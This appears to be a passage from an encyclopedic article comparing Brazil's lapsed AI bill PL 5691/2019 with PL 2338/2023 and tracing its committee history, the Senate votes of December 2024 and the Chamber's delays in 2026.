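The substitute that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 kept Pacheco's basic design. Brasil de Fato reported that it classifies systems by their impact on human life and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level of risk. The commission had approved a revised text on 5 December, and Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* judged that this text still protected fundamental rights.

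This comparison cites the article numbers of PL 2338 as introduced, then describes the changes in Gomes's supplement. The commission revised the text again before the vote, so the final numbering and details may differ.

Several of Valentim's provisions have counterparts in later bills, but this doesn't show that their drafters took them from him. Pacheco's justification lists PL 5051, PL 21 and PL 872 as earlier proposals, but not PL 5691. Many of the shared ideas were also in the OECD principles.

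Valentim wanted every AI solution to have tools for human intervention. In Pacheco's bill, Article 10 provides for human review of decisions with significant effects, and Article 20 requires that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to override or stop it. Gomes limited the separate right to a human decision to high-risk systems and made people's rights depend on technical feasibility. These provisions are narrower than Valentim's requirement but much stronger where they apply.

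The counterpart bill is clearly stronger on non-discrimination. Article 12 prohibits systems that may lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination, direct or indirect, and Article 20 requires measures against bias in the data of high-risk systems. Valentim's item neither defines discrimination nor gives a method for preventing it.

Pacheco's original bill has no equivalent of the just transition for workers in Valentim's bill, although Article 17 treats AI used to hire, dismiss or monitor workers as high risk. By late 2024, Article 56 of the draft had guidelines on protecting workers, to which Gomes added continuous training. Like Valentim's, these guidelines direct public policy and create no benefit for someone who loses a job. The high-risk rules go further because they bind employers.

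Valentim's PL 5691 supported research through investment, research funds and tax relief. Pacheco's original bill was weaker on public money and had no tax incentive, but it offered regulatory sandboxes (Articles 38 to 41) and a copyright exception for data mining (Article 42). Gomes added a simplified regime for innovation, scientific research and projects in the public interest. Companies could use these measures more directly than Valentim's guidelines, which depended on later laws and budgets.

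PL 5691 would have made training technology professionals in AI a guideline. Pacheco's Article 2 mentions only access to education and awareness of AI. Gomes's addition on continuous training is broader than PL 5691's guideline because it covers workers in general, but it is no more enforceable.

Valentim wanted government to improve the quality and efficiency of public services. The closest match is Article 2 of Pacheco's bill, which includes research to stimulate public-sector innovation, a weaker commitment. However, Article 21 gives citizens protections that PL 5691 lacked. Before using a high-risk system, a public body would have to hold a consultation and a public hearing. It would also have to use data tested for bias, and stop using the system if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks.

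## How was it joined to the other bills, and why did it lapse?

The Senate considered PL 5691 separately for almost four years before joining it to the other AI bills in August 2023. The bill came closest to a vote in June 2022, when the science committee (CCT) put it on an agenda and then took it off. By 2023 Pacheco had filed a much longer bill, and the Senate was using that one as the basis for its AI law.

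### Waiting in committee, 2019 to 2023

Carvalho asked for a public hearing on 10 December 2019, five days after he became rapporteur. The CCT approved his request on 12 February 2020 but never held the hearing. The next step in the Senado Federal log came 25 months later, on 24 March 2022, when the committee approved a second request from Carvalho, to drop the hearing. The log does not include a reason for the gap, but the pandemic disrupted committee work from March 2020 and probably caused much of the delay.

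The bill then moved quickly. Carvalho delivered his favourable report on 13 April 2022, and the CCT scheduled the bill for its meeting of 29 June. If the CCT had approved it, only the committee on constitution and justice (CCJ) would still have had to consider it. But on the day of the meeting the CCT withdrew the bill so that Carvalho could re-examine it, and he never filed another report. The log again contains no explanation. Carvalho may have wanted to wait for a commission of jurists that was drafting a text on the same subject.

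PL 5691 carried over into the new legislature, and Carvalho became its rapporteur again in March 2023. In June the Senate moved it to a new committee on communication and digital law (CCDD), which appointed him rapporteur for a third time on 13 July. The log records no opposition to the bill in any of these years, so it seems to have stalled because it wasn't a priority.

### The jurists and the coalition's letter

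Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had set up the commission of jurists (CJSUBIA) in 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. The jurists were to help draft a substitute for PL 5051, PL 21 and PL 872, which the Senate was already processing jointly, with Gomes as rapporteur. Their work therefore covered Valentim's PL 5051, while his other AI bill, PL 5691, stayed with the CCT.

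On 18 April 2022, five days after Carvalho delivered his report, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) wrote to Pacheco, Cueva and Gomes, recommending that the Senate join PL 5691 to the other three bills and that the jurists consider all four. The coalition, which then had 51 member organisations, pointed out that PL 5691 also set objectives, principles and guidelines for government action on AI. It argued that the bills covered similar subjects and that such a complex topic needed a single debate. It didn't say whether it thought PL 5691 was a good bill.

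The coalition had a strong case for joining the bills. Vital do Rêgo had copied most of PL 872 from PL 5691, so the jurists were studying the copy without the original. If the two committees had approved PL 5691 separately, the Senate could have sent the Chamber one general AI bill while it was still preparing another. But Valentim's bill already had a favourable report, and joining it to the others would have made it wait for a draft that the jurists hadn't yet written.

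The Senate did not advance PL 5691. The jurists finished their work without it, and Pacheco used much of their draft in PL 2338/2023. This may be why his justification for that bill doesn't mention PL 5691.

### The joining orders

On 27 July 2023 Jorge Kajuru, a senator for Goiás, filed request 671/2023, asking the Senate to join PL 5691 to PL 2338, PL 21 and the bills already joined to PL 21. The Senate granted the request on 16 August, 16 months after the coalition's letter, in an order covering six bills. A second order, on 21 February 2024, added four more.

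| Bill | Author | Subject | Joined by the order of | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL 5051/2019 | Valentim | Principles for using AI | August 2023 | Lapsed |
| PL 5691/2019 | Valentim | National AI Policy | August 2023 | Lapsed |
| PL 21/2020 | Eduardo Bismarck | Principles and guidelines for AI | August 2023 | Lapsed |
| PL 872/2021 | Vital do Rêgo | Use of AI | August 2023 | Lapsed |
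| PL 2338/2023 | Pacheco | Rights, risk levels and duties | August 2023 | Approved as a substitute |
| PL 3592/2023 | Rodrigo Cunha | AI images and audio of dead people | August 2023 | Lapsed |
| PL 145/2024 | Chico Rodrigues | AI in advertising | February 2024 | Removed from the file |
| PL 146/2024 | Chico Rodrigues | Heavier penalties for certain crimes that involve AI | February 2024 | Removed from the file |
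| PL 210/2024 | Marcos do Val | Principles for using AI | February 2024 | Lapsed |
| PL 266/2024 | Vital do Rêgo | AI as an aid to doctors, lawyers and judges | February 2024 | Lapsed |

Once in the file, PL 5691 could no longer pass by terminative decision and had to go to the plenary with the rest.

The Senate separated Chico Rodrigues's two bills from the others at his request on 26 June 2024, after Gomes had already recommended that both lapse. They continued on their own and were not among the bills archived that December. The log of PL 5691 contains no similar request from Valentim. He would have had a weaker argument for separation, since Rodrigues's bills proposed narrow changes to the consumer and criminal codes, while PL 5691 dealt with many of the same subjects as PL 2338.

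### The AI commission

The joint file went to a temporary internal commission on AI (CTIA), which the Senate had created at Pacheco's proposal on 15 August 2023, the day before the first joining order. The commission was to examine the bills related to the jurists' final report and any new bills on the subject. It had 13 full members and 13 alternates. They elected Carlos Viana of Podemos, Valentim's party, as chair. Viana appointed Gomes, of the Liberal Party, as rapporteur.

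Pacheco had unusual influence over the process. While presiding over the Senate, he set up the jurists' commission, filed a bill based on its draft and proposed the commission that would examine that bill. This helps explain why the discussion centred on PL 2338, though the bill was also far more detailed than its rivals.

Valentim and Vital do Rêgo were full members of the commission, and Carvalho was an alternate, but the commission's work increasingly focused on Pacheco's bill. It held ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, on topics that included the jurists' report, health, elections, cybercrime and the labour market. It held four more in 2024, all to inform its work on PL 2338. The speakers that year included representatives of Google, the banking federation Febraban and the union confederation CUT, as well as the singer Marisa Monte. The hearing that Carvalho had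 requested for Valentim's two bills never took place.

Senators proposed 198 amendments to PL 2338 in the commission. The log lists none by Valentim, although an amendment was the obvious way to save part of a bill that was about to lapse. Vanderlan Cardoso, for example, proposed that the federal government allocate money and create programmes for AI training and research, which is close to what PL 5691 was meant to encourage. Gomes accepted part of that amendment.

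Valentim had tried this approach earlier for his other bill, PL 5051. He proposed an amendment to add its rules on human decisions and the supervisor's liability to PL 872. Gomes rejected the amendment in his June 2024 report, which the Senado Federal published with the commission's agenda. He argued that many systems exist to work without supervision, such as the automatic settings of a digital camera and the systems that protect electrical networks, which have to act faster than a person can. He said this was the only proposal on principles that the substitute left out.

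### One report for the whole file

Gomes filed his first report on 7 June 2024 and a revised one on 18 June. He supplemented it in July, November and December as new amendments came in. In every version, he recommended that the Senate approve PL 2338 in the form of a substitute and declare PL 5691 lapsed.

In the reasoning that the Senado Federal published, he considered PL 2338 the most comprehensive bill in the file because it combined general principles with specific rules. He described PL 5691, PL 5051, PL 21, PL 872 and PL 210 as essentially lists of principles, and found that PL 2338 generally covered them, with some differences in the legislative choices. He therefore proposed to build a single text on PL 2338, Pacheco's bill, and add what he could from the others, which would then lapse as a matter of procedure. The later supplement by Gomes kept this reasoning.

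Gomes was right about the principles, since all the bills called for AI that is transparent, safe and free of discriminatory bias, and Valentim's list differed little from the one in the substitute. His argument is weaker for the rest of PL 5691. He mentioned the policy's instruments and its agreements with outside partners when he summarised the bill, but he treated it only as a set of principles when he explained why it should lapse. He did not say what would replace the sectoral funds, or whether Brazil still needed a national policy in statute.

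He also found nothing legally wrong with PL 5691. He concluded that all the bills in the file were constitutional, and he called the initiatives positive. He could have recommended rejecting the bill if it had been defective.

### The votes of December 2024

The commission took nearly six months to vote on Gomes's report. On 18 June, two senators asked for more time to study it, and on 9 July the commission postponed its decision. Marcos Rogério, a member of Gomes's party, had filed requests to delay both the debate and the vote. The commission then waited until 28 November to hear the next version.

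On 5 December the commission approved the report, including the recommendation that PL 5691 and six other bills lapse. The plenary agreed the same day to treat the matter as urgent but put off the debate. Senators kept proposing amendments to the substitute, reaching number 244 by 10 December, and three parties asked for separate votes on particular amendments to it.

The plenary approved the substitute on 10 December. According to the Senado Federal log, the seven other bills lapsed as a result and would go to the archive. There was no vote on Valentim's bill. The vote on the substitute doesn't show how many senators were for or against a National AI Policy, because a senator who fully supported PL 5691 could have voted for the substitute or opposed it for going much further than Valentim had. Carvalho was the only rapporteur to make a recommendation on PL 5691 by itself, and he was in favour.

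### A bill from the President

PL 2338 went to the Chamber of Deputies without any of the bills that had accompanied it. A year later, on 8 December 2025, the President sent Congress a separate bill to create a national AI governance system (Message 1.845). Marques Junior (2025), a director of the bar institute IAB, noted that the new bill would change provisions already in PL 2338.

Gomes had already proposed a similar system in June 2024. But a bill from the President reduces the risk of a defect of initiative, which was probably one reason for sending it.

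The bill divides the work among several bodies:

- A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the data protection agency (ANPD), would set national AI policy and approve strategic guidelines for regulation.
- The ANPD would issue binding general rules, for example on impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. It would also regulate any activity that has no regulator of its own.
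- Sector regulators would write specific rules for their own fields, audit high-risk systems and impose penalties. They could also add new uses to the high-risk list after studying the likely impact and consulting the people affected.
- Two advisory committees would represent civil society, business and scientists.

This would settle where the loan applicant in Natal could take a complaint, which PL 5691 did not specify. It would probably be the Central Bank, although the bill leaves the executive to name the sector regulators by decree.

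The council would also be responsible for much of the work that Valentim had wanted to give to government without naming a specific body. Its tasks would include encouraging research, coordinating public projects with private partners and drawing up guidelines to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

### The Chamber's delays in 2026

A special committee of the Chamber took up PL 2338, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that he expected the whole Chamber to vote by the end of the month.

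Motta abandoned that timetable almost at once. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that he postponed the vote on 9 June and said that progress depended on first talking to the Senate. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*.

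Motta had a practical reason to want an agreement. PL 2338 began in the Senate, so senators can refuse any changes the Chamber makes. If Gomes had built his substitute on PL 21, which began in the Chamber, the deputies would have made the final decision.

By mid-July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections. According to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum while they had to adapt to the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

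On 1 October, PL 2338 was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Those proposals are now in the same position as Valentim's bill after August 2023. If the Chamber approves a version of PL 2338, most of them are likely to lapse without votes of their own.

The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described the bill's requirement that AI developers pay rights holders. No report of a vote had appeared by early December.

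The next Congress takes office in February 2027 and may be less willing to pass the AI bill. The Liberal Party won 121 seats in the Chamber and 28 in the Senate, and is set to become the largest party in Congress. In *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*, an article on a separate bill, Fleck and Martins (2026) wrote that any regulation of technology is expected to be extremely difficult to pass under the new Congress. The AI bill may be a partial exception because Gomes, a Liberal Party senator, wrote the version that the Senate approved.
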